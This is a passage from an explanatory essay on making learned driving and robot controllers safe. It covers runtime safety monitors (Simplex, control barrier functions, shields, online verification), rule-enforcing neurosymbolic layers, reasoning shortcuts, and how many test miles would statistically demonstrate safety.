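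The tests are also too small to settle whether learning scales better than rules. Waymo's study of larger models used up to 500,000 hours of driving, about 390 times as much as nuPlan contains. The work-zone study provides limited evidence on whether more data helps. Ghosh and colleagues retrained PlanTF on the reconstructed scenes, and it improved in all 17 cities even when the new data came from only one of them, without anyone writing a rule about cones. But with data from every city, it only reached about the level of Diffusion Planner, less than half of PDM-Closed's score.

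None of these comparisons includes Tesla's or Wayve's software. Results from their cars on the road would not isolate the learned planner's performance if separate safety layers can override it. A more direct test of the information argument would be to train two planners on the perception network of a large, current system, giving one planner all the network's internal features and the other only its list of objects. Look proposes a related step, repeating the replacement with other end-to-end models and with the simulator's true object positions. That could show how many of the 131 shared crashes were due to perception.

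## Can a verified monitor make an unverified driver safe?

A learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism scored highest in the work-zone test. Such a mechanism is a runtime monitor, which checks another component during operation and can override it. A monitor can be far simpler than the planner it checks. If engineers verify the monitor and whatever takes over when it intervenes, they may be able to prove that a car avoids certain accidents without proving anything about its planner.

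### A simple controller behind a complex one

The classic version of this design is Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) takes it from a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. Decision logic monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

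In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. A slow sorting method is easy to verify, but a fast one may be too complicated to prove correct. The system runs the fast program but only lets it rearrange the items, not change, add or delete them. A small verified component then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

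This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. Nobody can calculate whether a steering command is "correct" in the same way, so Sha proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still recover if the machine carried out the command. The system rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest. He cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years, and the normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

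Engineers could instead build several complex controllers and let them vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, gives the simple model that Sha used to argue against this. A program's reliability in the model is

*R = e^(−C/E)*

where *C* is its complexity and *E* the effort spent on it. With a complexity of 1 and an effort of 10, one program has a reliability of 90%. If three teams share the same effort, each program has a reliability of 74%, and the majority is right 83% of the time, even if the programs fail independently. The formula is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows why Sha preferred to spend effort on one simple, reliable core.

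The core also needs protection from the software it supervises. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs on time and works despite every fault they have allowed for. A learned planner that overloads a shared computer could delay the fallback even if it never proposes a bad path.

### When must the switch act?

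A robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its brakes respond after 0.1 seconds and slow it at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.2 metres during the delay and another 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so the monitor must switch to the brakes while the wall is still at least 1.2 metres away. If it switches at 1.1 metres, the robot hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second.

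The states from which the fallback can still succeed form what Sha calls the recovery region. For this robot, they are all the combinations of speed *v* and gap *d* with

*d ≥ 0.1v + v²/4*

At 1 metre per second the gap has to be at least 0.35 metres, and at 3 metres per second at least 2.55. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller at the edge of this region, before the machine reaches the edge of danger. Foo compares waiting until then to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall. For more complicated machines, Sha's method is to look for the largest ellipsoid that lies within the permitted states and that the machine cannot leave once the simple controller is in charge.

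The threshold must also allow for the distance the robot travels between checks. If the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, that distance is up to 0.2 metres, which raises the threshold to 1.4 metres. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it takes over again as soon as the gap exceeds the threshold, the robot may lurch forward and brake repeatedly.

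### Changing a command as little as safety permits

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely when it intervenes. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. For the robot, *h* could be its distance from the wall beyond a small margin. They then require every command to satisfy

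*ḣ ≥ −αh*

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive number. The robot may approach the wall quickly while it is far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Among all the commands that satisfy the condition, a program picks the one closest to what the learned controller requested.

With *α* = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when *h* is 2 metres, and at up to 1 metre per second when *h* is 1 metre. If the learned controller outputs an approach speed of 2 metres per second when *h* is 1 metre, the filter reduces it to 1 metre per second. The filter would leave a speed of 0.8 metres per second unchanged, and it does not restrict movement parallel to the wall.

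The guarantee holds only if some command satisfies the condition in every state the machine can reach. With *α* = 2, the filter would allow 2 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre. The permitted speed would then fall at 4 metres per second squared, twice the brakes' limit, and the robot would break the condition almost at once. With *α* = 1, it falls at 2 metres per second squared, which the brakes can just achieve. The machine must also start in a safe state, move as its equations predict and follow its commands closely. Delays need an extra allowance here too.

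### Removing actions with a shield

Some rules concern the order of events rather than distance. Engineers can write them in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. One rule for a warehouse robot might be

`always (battery empty → at charger)`

A shield is a program that removes any action that could make the robot break a safety rule, even several steps later. Engineers build it from a model that lists the possible states, the robot's actions and the events around it. An algorithm first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks each state in which every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. While the robot is running, the shield removes any action that could lead to a marked state.

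Suppose the robot is three moves from the charger and has enough charge for four, and that waiting uses as much charge as moving. If it moved further away, it would be four moves from the charger with charge for three, so the shield removes that action. The robot may wait once, but after that it can only move towards the charger. The learned controller chooses freely among the remaining actions, so the shield restricts it only when the robot is close to breaking the rule.

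The shield's guarantee holds only if the robot starts in an unmarked state and the model includes everything that can happen around it. If another robot can block the aisle for one move, the shield has to keep one unit of charge in reserve. If the other robot can block the aisle indefinitely, the program marks every state away from the charger, and the robot can never leave. The method also works only for rules that a robot breaks at a definite moment. A rule that the robot must eventually deliver a parcel has no such moment, because the robot could always deliver it later. Large models are as difficult to handle here as in model checking.

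### Checking every plan on the road

Traffic changes too quickly for engineers to calculate all the safe states in advance. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes a method that checks each new plan while the car is driving. The goal is "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

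The method first predicts every position that each road user could legally reach. A car travelling at 10 metres per second might brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop after about 6 metres. Or it might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared to a speed limit of 14 metres per second and be 39 metres away after three seconds, so the method has to allow for every position between the two.

It then looks for a fallback path that branches off from the intended one, avoids all those positions, and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still before a junction. If it finds one, the car carries out the first part of its intended plan. Otherwise the car follows the fallback from the previous cycle, which is still valid because the earlier prediction covered everything other road users could legally do. This is an argument by induction, like the one behind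 the safe following distance in RSS.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes a test based on a left turn recorded in Munich. While the car waited for a cyclist to pass, the checker could not rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle, so it rejected the planned turn between 2.4 and 5.4 seconds into the scene. The fallback would have stopped the car at the junction. The checker approved the turn after the cyclist had passed.

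Pek repeated the scene with a planner that ignored all other traffic. The car still turned safely, but it followed fallback paths more often and braked at up to 6 metres per second squared. Some harsh braking is to be expected because the fallbacks branch off at the last possible moment. The result is good evidence that the safety of the turn did not depend on the planner.

A scene with a pedestrian shows the limits of legal safety. A man looking at his phone stepped off the pavement in front of the car. The standard prediction would have excluded this, because the method's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles. Pek removed that constraint for the man before he crossed, and the car slowed down in time. Pek notes that a separate predictive module could decide when to drop such a constraint. An inattentive pedestrian's safety would then depend on that module, which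 would probably be learned.

According to Pek, the car followed only safe paths in all the scenarios, which included over a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series. He also found that the checker did not make the car overly cautious in recorded traffic. In a simulator study with 31 participants, the checker appeared to make people feel safer and more comfortable. But the version with the checker received information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary cruise control ignored, so this information may explain some of the difference.

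### Fewer collisions and sometimes fewer completed tasks

With robot arms, researchers can better measure how much a filter impairs performance, because they can repeat the same tasks with and without it. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a control barrier function to the learned robot model π0.5 and tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's way.

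Their filter solves Poisson's equation on a map of occupied space. The solution is shaped like a membrane pinned down at the surface of every obstacle and pushed up everywhere else. Its height serves as *h*, since it is zero at the obstacles and positive in free space. The filter applies the condition to hundreds of points on the arm and any object it is holding. The table compares this filter with no filter and with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the robot's hand. Each row covers 1,600 runs.

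| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Both filters helped the robot complete more tasks overall, because they prevented collisions that would have ended a run. VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. In the tasks that varied the target object, it lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Many failures occurred when the filter pushed the arm off its planned path and the learned model then reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

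In principle, a filter that covers the whole arm should allow no collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the sensors never recorded, objects that slipped in the gripper, and faults in the simulated contacts. They also ran the filter on a physical arm, which completed two tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. This shows that the filter can run fast enough on real equipment, but the test was too small to estimate a failure rate.

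For another filter, the trade-off between avoiding collisions and completing tasks was sharper when obstacles moved. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the filter reduced the collision rate from 84.5% to 29.0% in one group of tasks but lowered task success from 86.5% to 66.5%. They call its central condition a practical safety margin, not a formal guarantee. The filter also protects only the robot's hand.

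A safety filter can disrupt a robot's task less by slowing the robot down than by steering it away. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that keeps a robot arm on its planned path and slows it when a person is close. In a sorting task with a person nearby, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with this filter and 43% of the time with one based on a control barrier function. A learned controller probably copes better with being slowed because the arm stays in positions similar to those in the training data. But slowing down on the same path protects people only if a slow or stationary arm is safe for them.

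### What companies say they build

Several companies describe similar combinations in their own documents. Aurora uses a "proposer-ranker" design for its trucks. According to *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024), the proposer generates many behaviours several times a second, all of which the truck can physically carry out. The ranker scores them, largely by how likely an expert human driver would be to choose each one. Written rules, which Aurora calls invariants, exclude proposals such as leaving the roadway or avoiding one collision by causing another, however human-like they are.

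Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, lists stopping at red lights as another invariant. He argues that a network may learn from human drivers to roll through stop signs, and that developers of pure end-to-end systems will have to patch such habits one at a time. Many of the invariants cover rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on a motorway, for which few recordings of good driving exist. Rules are a sensible way to handle such events, but people still have to think of the events first. Neither article reports how often the invariants intervene or how many dangerous plans they stop.

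Nvidia's *Self-Driving Safety Report* describes a platform that combines deep learning with traditional software and uses diverse computers, sensors and programs. Nvidia has since announced a design in which a learned system drives and a classical safety system runs beside it. Mobileye presents the RSS rules as a layer that limits what a planner may do, and Waymo has described a check on the paths its learned model generates. Waymo's check, whatever it covers, did not keep the company's cars out of closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026.

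These designs differ in what happens after a rejection. Aurora's ranker needs at least one acceptable proposal, so its safety depends partly on the proposer. A Simplex design has a separate fallback that works even if every learned proposal is bad.

### When both channels miss the same obstacle

Even a flawless monitor will approve a path that hits a child if the child is missing from its input. Bagnell acknowledges that engineers can write a rule about leaving the roadway only if the system has a meaningful notion of a roadway. In a self-driving truck, that notion generally comes from a learned perception system, so the proof shows only that the truck stays on whatever the network has labelled as road.

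Park and colleagues' results show how much a filter depends on its input. In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 90.0% of runs without a filter. With a filter given only the obstacle's starting position, it collided in 90.5%. With their own filter, which updated the positions at every step, it collided in 30.5%.

Some filters use information from the controller they check. Park and colleagues read the learned model's internal signals to determine which object it is going to touch, and the filter stops treating that object as an obstacle. This saves computation, but if the model reaches for the wrong object, the filter may exempt that object too. The filter in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) is itself a network that works from camera images. It needs less information than the two filters it was compared with,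 which received the person's true position. But engineers would then need to assure a second network to trust the first.

A second perception channel can help if it fails at different times. Suppose each of two channels misses an obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in 100 million cases. If 1% of one channel's misses have a cause that also affects the other, the rate is

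*1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million*

which is 100 times as high. For a fleet that encounters 10 million obstacles a day, this is the difference between one joint miss every ten days and ten joint misses a day.

The driver and its monitor can fail together for several reasons. Two networks may have learned from the same recordings. Heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar together, and a van can hide a child from both. According to Foo's slides, engineers have no method to ensure that different versions of a program fail independently, and no reliable way to measure the effect if they do not. Testing for shared misses takes a lot of data. If 1% of misses were shared, a sample of 300 misses would still have about a 5% chance of containing no shared ones. If one obstacle in 10,000 were missed, collecting 300 misses would take about 3 million labelled obstacles.

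One way to reduce shared failures is to give the monitor its own sensors. NVIDIA lists radar and lidar as sources of diversity and redundancy for perception. Radar does not depend on daylight, so darkness should rarely cause it and a camera to fail together. Separate sensors remove some shared causes of failure, but neither the driver nor the monitor can detect a child who is completely hidden.

Engineers can also simplify the monitor's task to detecting whether something occupies the space ahead, without identifying it. Wilkinson and colleagues' physical robot uses a map of occupied space, built from lidar and depth cameras. The map marks a small cube of space as occupied after enough sensor readings from it. A monitor that tracked objects' positions without classifying them could probably have stopped Uber's car in Tempe.

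However, a monitor that only maps occupied space cannot detect violations such as passing a stopped school bus or driving between the cones of a closed lane, because nothing solid blocks the car's path. A monitor for these cases has to recognise the stop arm or the meaning of the cones, which probably requires another trained network. The case for a simple, independent monitor is therefore strongest for collisions with objects that reflect a clear signal, and much weaker for the kinds of failure behind most of Waymo's recalls.

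### Needless interventions and missing fallbacks

A simple detector may also react to steam from a manhole or a drifting plastic bag. A checker that allows for every legal movement will reject some plans that would have turned out well. Pek measures this with the false discovery rate, the share of interventions that were unnecessary. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 10 hours. In 1,000 hours it intervenes 101 times, and 100 of those, or 99%, are unnecessary.

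Each needless stop may cause a rear-end collision, so engineers are tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Uber added a one-second braking delay because of false alarms, but the delay also applied when an alarm was correct. A safety argument therefore has to include the accidents the monitor causes as well as those it prevents.

Sometimes no safe command exists. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned filter for a robot arm. The filter often fails when two obstacles are close together, and may steer the arm away from one and into the other. Park and colleagues' robot makes an emergency stop if its program finds no safe command, but a stationary arm can't avoid an obstacle moving towards it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that their arm would have to exceed its speed limits to avoid a fast enough obstacle.

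Stopping is a safe fallback for a car only in some places. Pek's method rejects any fallback that ends inside a junction, but someone has to identify the other unsafe places and mark them on the map. After a collision with a pedestrian, the car may be in a state for which engineers have not proved any fallback safe.

Lower speed helps with most of these problems. The robot that needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second needs 0.35 metres from 1 metre per second, and its sensors have more time to detect an obstacle they missed at first. But the car beside the parked van would have to slow to about 9.6 mph if a child could appear 4 metres ahead instead of 6, and on a street lined with parked vans it would have to drive the whole way at that speed.

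## Can rules be built into the learning itself?

A monitor checks a network's output without changing the network. Engineers can also put rules into the network's training, into its last layer, or into a program that reasons from its output. Researchers call systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic "neurosymbolic."

### One rule, three methods

Suppose a network scores each colour of a traffic light separately, and for one blurred image it gives "red" 0.8 and "green" 0.6. If the software accepts every label above 0.5, it outputs a light that is red and green at once. The rule against this is

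`not red, or not green`

One method is to penalise the network during training. If the two scores are independent probabilities, the chance that both labels apply is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the chance that the output obeys the rule is 0.52. The training program adds a penalty to the loss, for instance

*−log(0.52) = 0.65*

If "green" falls to 0.1, the penalty drops to 0.08, so training favours weights that keep the two scores from both being high. The penalty depends only on the outputs, so the network can also learn from it on unlabelled images. But nothing enforces the rule once the network is in use, so the network can still break it on a new image. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) describes such methods as satisfying constraints only "in expectation".

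An output layer can enforce the rule on every image. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. In the example, it divides each remaining probability by 0.52.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.48 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.32 | 0.62 |
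| Green only | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.15 |

This guarantees that no image, however strange, leads to a light being labelled both red and green, but the label can still be wrong. If the light is red but the network gives "green" 0.8 and "red" 0.6, the layer outputs only "green". Unless engineers record the original scores, the layer also removes a contradiction that could have warned other software of a problem.

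Another layer, CCN+, corrects the labels one at a time in a fixed order (*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, 2026), and that order can determine which label it keeps. If "green" comes before "red", the layer keeps "green" and removes "red", even though the network scored "red" higher.

The remaining method is a logic program that works out the answer from concepts the network predicts. A small program might tell the car to go if the light is green and no pedestrian is in the road, and otherwise to stop. DeepProbLog, a system of this type, calculates the probability of each action by adding up the probabilities of the concept combinations that lead to it. If the road is empty and the program excludes a light that is both colours, the example gives "go" a probability of 0.23 and "stop" 0.77. The method guarantees that the action follows from the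 predicted concepts by the written rules, but the network can still predict the wrong concepts.

A program like this also lets the network learn concepts without labels for them. If the driver in a recording stopped, training adjusts the network's scores for the light and the pedestrian to make "stop" more probable.

Like model checking, all the exact methods need far more computation as the number of labels grows, and 41 yes-or-no labels have about 2.2 trillion combinations. Converting the rules into a compact form helps only up to a point. According to *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026), existing methods can guarantee the rules or scale, but not both. The paper's own layer did both on three benchmarks, none of which involved driving. In a pathfinding task on a 30-by-30 grid, it always produced a valid path, while approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time. Its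 Sudoku boards obey the rules by construction, but only 66% were correct.

### Testing detectors against 243 requirements

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured how often driving detectors break such rules. The researchers used 22 videos, each about eight minutes long, in which people had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box some of 41 labels. They wrote 243 requirements that all the human labels satisfied. Of these, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together. For example, a traffic light cannot turn left (*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). Others connect several labels, such as the requirement that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the requirements permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

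Six leading detectors of the time broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes labelled a light both red and green. But many of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictory ones. Under two of the requirements, a box must have certain labels, so a box with no labels breaks both. The typical prediction broke about two requirements. The share of predictions with a violation rose to 99% when the researchers raised the minimum score for a label, which leaves more boxes without labels.

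Giunchiglia and colleagues then added the rules as training penalties, corrections to the output, or both. The table shows the results for a detector called RCGRU. The score, out of 100, rises when a detector finds more of the labelled events with fewer false alarms.

| Version | Score | Always obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | no |
| Best training penalty | 31.78 | no |
| Output corrected with the fewest changes | 30.56 | yes |
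| Output corrected according to each label's reliability | 30.78 | yes |
| Penalty and corrected output | 31.81 | yes |

The penalties never reduced the number of violations significantly. Correcting the output with the fewest changes lowered the scores of all six detectors, probably because it often kept an unreliable label and removed a reliable one. Taking reliability into account avoided this loss. The gain of about one point is weak evidence that rules improve a network's perception, since the researchers reported the best of several settings and a different penalty lowered RCGRU's score to 29.57. The result on compliance is much stronger because it follows from how the correction works.

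Later work has made the penalties more practical. A survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), reports that a more efficient calculation cut the memory the penalties need from over 100 gibibytes to under 25. It also reports detection gains of up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the data had labels, which makes sense because penalties can use unlabelled images. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) applies formal verification to two small networks trained on the ROAD-R videos. It checks whether slight changes to an image can make them break a rule they had satisfied, which extends local robustness from a single label to a relation between several.

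### When a guaranteed rule is wrong

Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, because people don't always do so. An output layer with that rule could never have labelled Elaine Herzberg as crossing the road in Tempe, since she was outside a crossing. Even the rule that only pedestrians and cyclists cross would force the software to mislabel a deer crossing the road.

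Bortolotti and colleagues' own example has the same problem. Their rule is

`green and clear → forward`

which gives a probability of zero to waiting at a green light when the road is clear. A police officer may have told the car to wait. The qualification problem therefore affects rules inside a network as much as rules in a planner, and a guaranteed rule is worse than a penalty when it is wrong, because no evidence in the image can outweigh it.

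Bortolotti and colleagues also tested whether large language models could translate written descriptions into formal rules. The models often produced formulas similar to those of human experts, depending on how detailed the description was. This could save engineers time, but someone still has to check whether a rule excludes a situation that can happen.

### Stopping correctly for the wrong reason

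A system can obey every rule and act correctly in training even though its learned concepts don't mean what its designers intended. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. They describe a car whose program tells it to stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is in the road. The network learns only from the correct actions, and it classifies pedestrians as red lights, so the car still stops for them. Checking the car's actions would not reveal the mistake, even if the training data covered every situation.

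Engineers then use the same network in an ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency. A pedestrian steps out, the network again outputs "red light", and the program applies every rule correctly and keeps the ambulance moving.

The rule that a light is not red and green at once does not remove this shortcut. When a pedestrian is in front of a car at a green light, the network can output "red" and leave out "green". Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting how many interpretations of the images fit a set of examples. Suppose the light is always either red or green, and a pedestrian is either present or absent. The car should stop in three of these four situations. It acts correctly as long as the network assigns each of those three any description that leads to "stop", and assigns the fourth its own description. The number of interpretations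 that fit is therefore

*3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27*

and 26 of them are wrong. More recordings would not help, because they would show the same four situations.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The traffic-light rule has such a symmetry because a network that swaps "red" and "green" in every image still never outputs both.

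### What it costs to fix the concepts

Marconato and colleagues analyse several remedies. The table applies their method to the four situations, assuming the network also has to get the car's actions right.

| Remedy | What it requires | Interpretations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | correct actions only | 27 |
| Make the network keep enough information to reconstruct the image | no labels, but harder training | 6 |
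| Also train on the ambulance's correct actions | a second set of action labels | 4 |
| Label pedestrians | one concept label per image | 4 |
| Label pedestrians and lights | two concept labels per image | 1 |
| Make each concept depend only on its own part of the scene | no labels, but a suitable network design | 1 |

The ambulance's actions are useful because it responds differently to a red light and a pedestrian. All four remaining interpretations are correct about pedestrians, and can be wrong only about the colour of the light when a pedestrian is present.

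Separating the concepts seems to be the best remedy because it needs no labels, but it relies on the recordings covering every situation. If every pedestrian in them appears at a red light, a network that never reports pedestrians also fits the recordings, because the car stops for the light anyway.

Marconato and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with handwritten digits. When the training data covered all combinations, separating the concepts reduced the share of models with shortcuts from at least 83% to zero. When the data covered only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, shortcuts appeared even in models with separate concepts. For DeepProbLog, the researchers had to combine three further remedies, including some concept labels, to raise the concept score from almost 0 to 96 out of 100.

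DeepProbLog was also tested on real driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 concepts. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Adding the labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Labelling 21 concepts in 10,000 images takes 210,000 decisions, compared with 40,000 for the four actions. The labels also have to be right, and DeepProbLog remained poor at recognising the concepts needed for left turns because annotators had often marked them as absent when they were present.

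### Are these systems easier to assure?

Assurance is a stated aim of DARPA's programme for combining learning and rules, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, tests whether combined systems are easier to assure. The researchers built pairs of systems around the same type of network. In one system, the network learned the whole task, while in the other it passed concepts to a program written in Scallop, a language that keeps only the most likely ways of deriving each answer.

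The researchers measured accuracy, the reliability of confidence scores, and resistance to damaged inputs and deliberate attacks. The table gives results for programs that kept the three most likely derivations. "Lost to attack" is the share of a system's normal accuracy that an attacker could remove by slightly altering the input.

| Task | Accuracy, network only | Accuracy, with program | Lost to attack, network only | Lost to attack, with program |
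|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three handwritten digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Adding five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Small photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Finding a path between dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |

The program helped most with addition, where people know the exact rule and the network would otherwise have to learn it. With 5% of the training data, the combined system added three digits correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the network alone. In the photograph task, the program used looser facts, such as whether something is a means of transport or has wheels, and the combined system was less accurate than the network alone, with full or reduced training data. Its confidence scores were also less reliable on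 photographs, leaves and speech.

In the path-finding task, the combined system took a reasoning shortcut. It signalled its answer by turning a single dot on or off instead of marking the dots and lines in the image. Its accuracy alone did not reveal the shortcut, but plotting the intermediate facts, which the ordinary network did not provide, did. This is good evidence that explicit concepts make some faults easier to find. However, the combined system was also easier to attack than the ordinary network.

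None of these systems drove a vehicle, and their networks were small. The results suggest that built-in logic will help most where engineers can state the relationship exactly. A stopping distance is much easier to define this way than the appearance of a pedestrian. Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing methods are only partly sufficient for testing the network and the logic separately, and that some combined designs need adjusted or entirely new methods.

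### What advocates propose now

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) set out the current case for the approach in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and they place systems on a scale for each. The scale for assurances runs from networks trained without any requirements, through penalties and layers that exclude forbidden outputs, to networks with requirements built into their design. They see a "core open challenge" in balancing such assurances against their limits and the difficulty of scaling them, especially in complex real-world use. They have not yet defined measurements for the four scales.

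Advocates of neurosymbolic systems argue that such systems are already common, because companies routinely surround neural networks with hand-written code. Their most impressive examples end with an exact check of the output. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, uses a program called Lean to verify each proof. Engineers have no equivalent way to check whether a shape that a self-driving car detects beside a van is a child.

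In *NeuroStrata*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to autonomous vehicles. They propose that learned perception should produce a graph of the scene, with entries such as "pedestrian crossing road", and that engineers should formally verify the programs that use it. Their early tests used general video datasets. The unsolved problems they list include combining several kinds of sensor and coping with unfamiliar surroundings.

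Chiatti and colleagues want to replace much of industry's connecting code with logic that engineers can train together with the networks. Training could then use an error in a car's action to correct the perception that caused it. But when a perception network learns "pedestrian" from labelled boxes, the labels directly correct its misuse of the concept, and further training on the car's actions alone would weaken that correction. Engineers who adopt the proposal would therefore need to keep the concept labels and test the concepts separately from the driving.

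## Can distance driven stand in for proof?

A company can also test for safety without examining its software, by sending out a fleet and counting the crashes. If the cars go far enough with few enough deaths, the record is evidence of safety whether the software is learned or rule-based. But deaths are so rare per mile that the distance has to be very long.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

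Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to match the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, and the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is very nearly *e^(−Fn)*. The test should be long enough that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing it by luck. Setting *e^(−Fn)* to 0.05 gives

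*n = −ln(0.05)/F = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles*

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but a company would then have to deploy the cars widely before it knew whether they were safe.

A single death raises the required distance. If the fleet may have no more than one death, its chance of passing is *e^(−Fn)(1 + Fn)*. This falls to 5% when *Fn* is 4.74, which takes 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths raises the distance to 578 million. Regulators would also have to set the rules beforehand. If a company may continue to 435 million miles after one death in the first 275 million, a fleet no safer than human drivers has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

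Good fleets can fail this test too, since one with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate takes more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so they take far fewer miles to measure. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, which would take about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still prevent crashes from becoming fatal when no one is driving. This is reasonable if driverless cars have the same kinds of crash as people, only fewer, but not if they have unusual ones, like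 the dragging of a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem with much stricter reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

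Fixing faults as they appear does not make the method practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But the common faults show up first, and each later one takes longer to find. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

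Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the limit as a rule of thumb. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t/(t + t) = 1/2*

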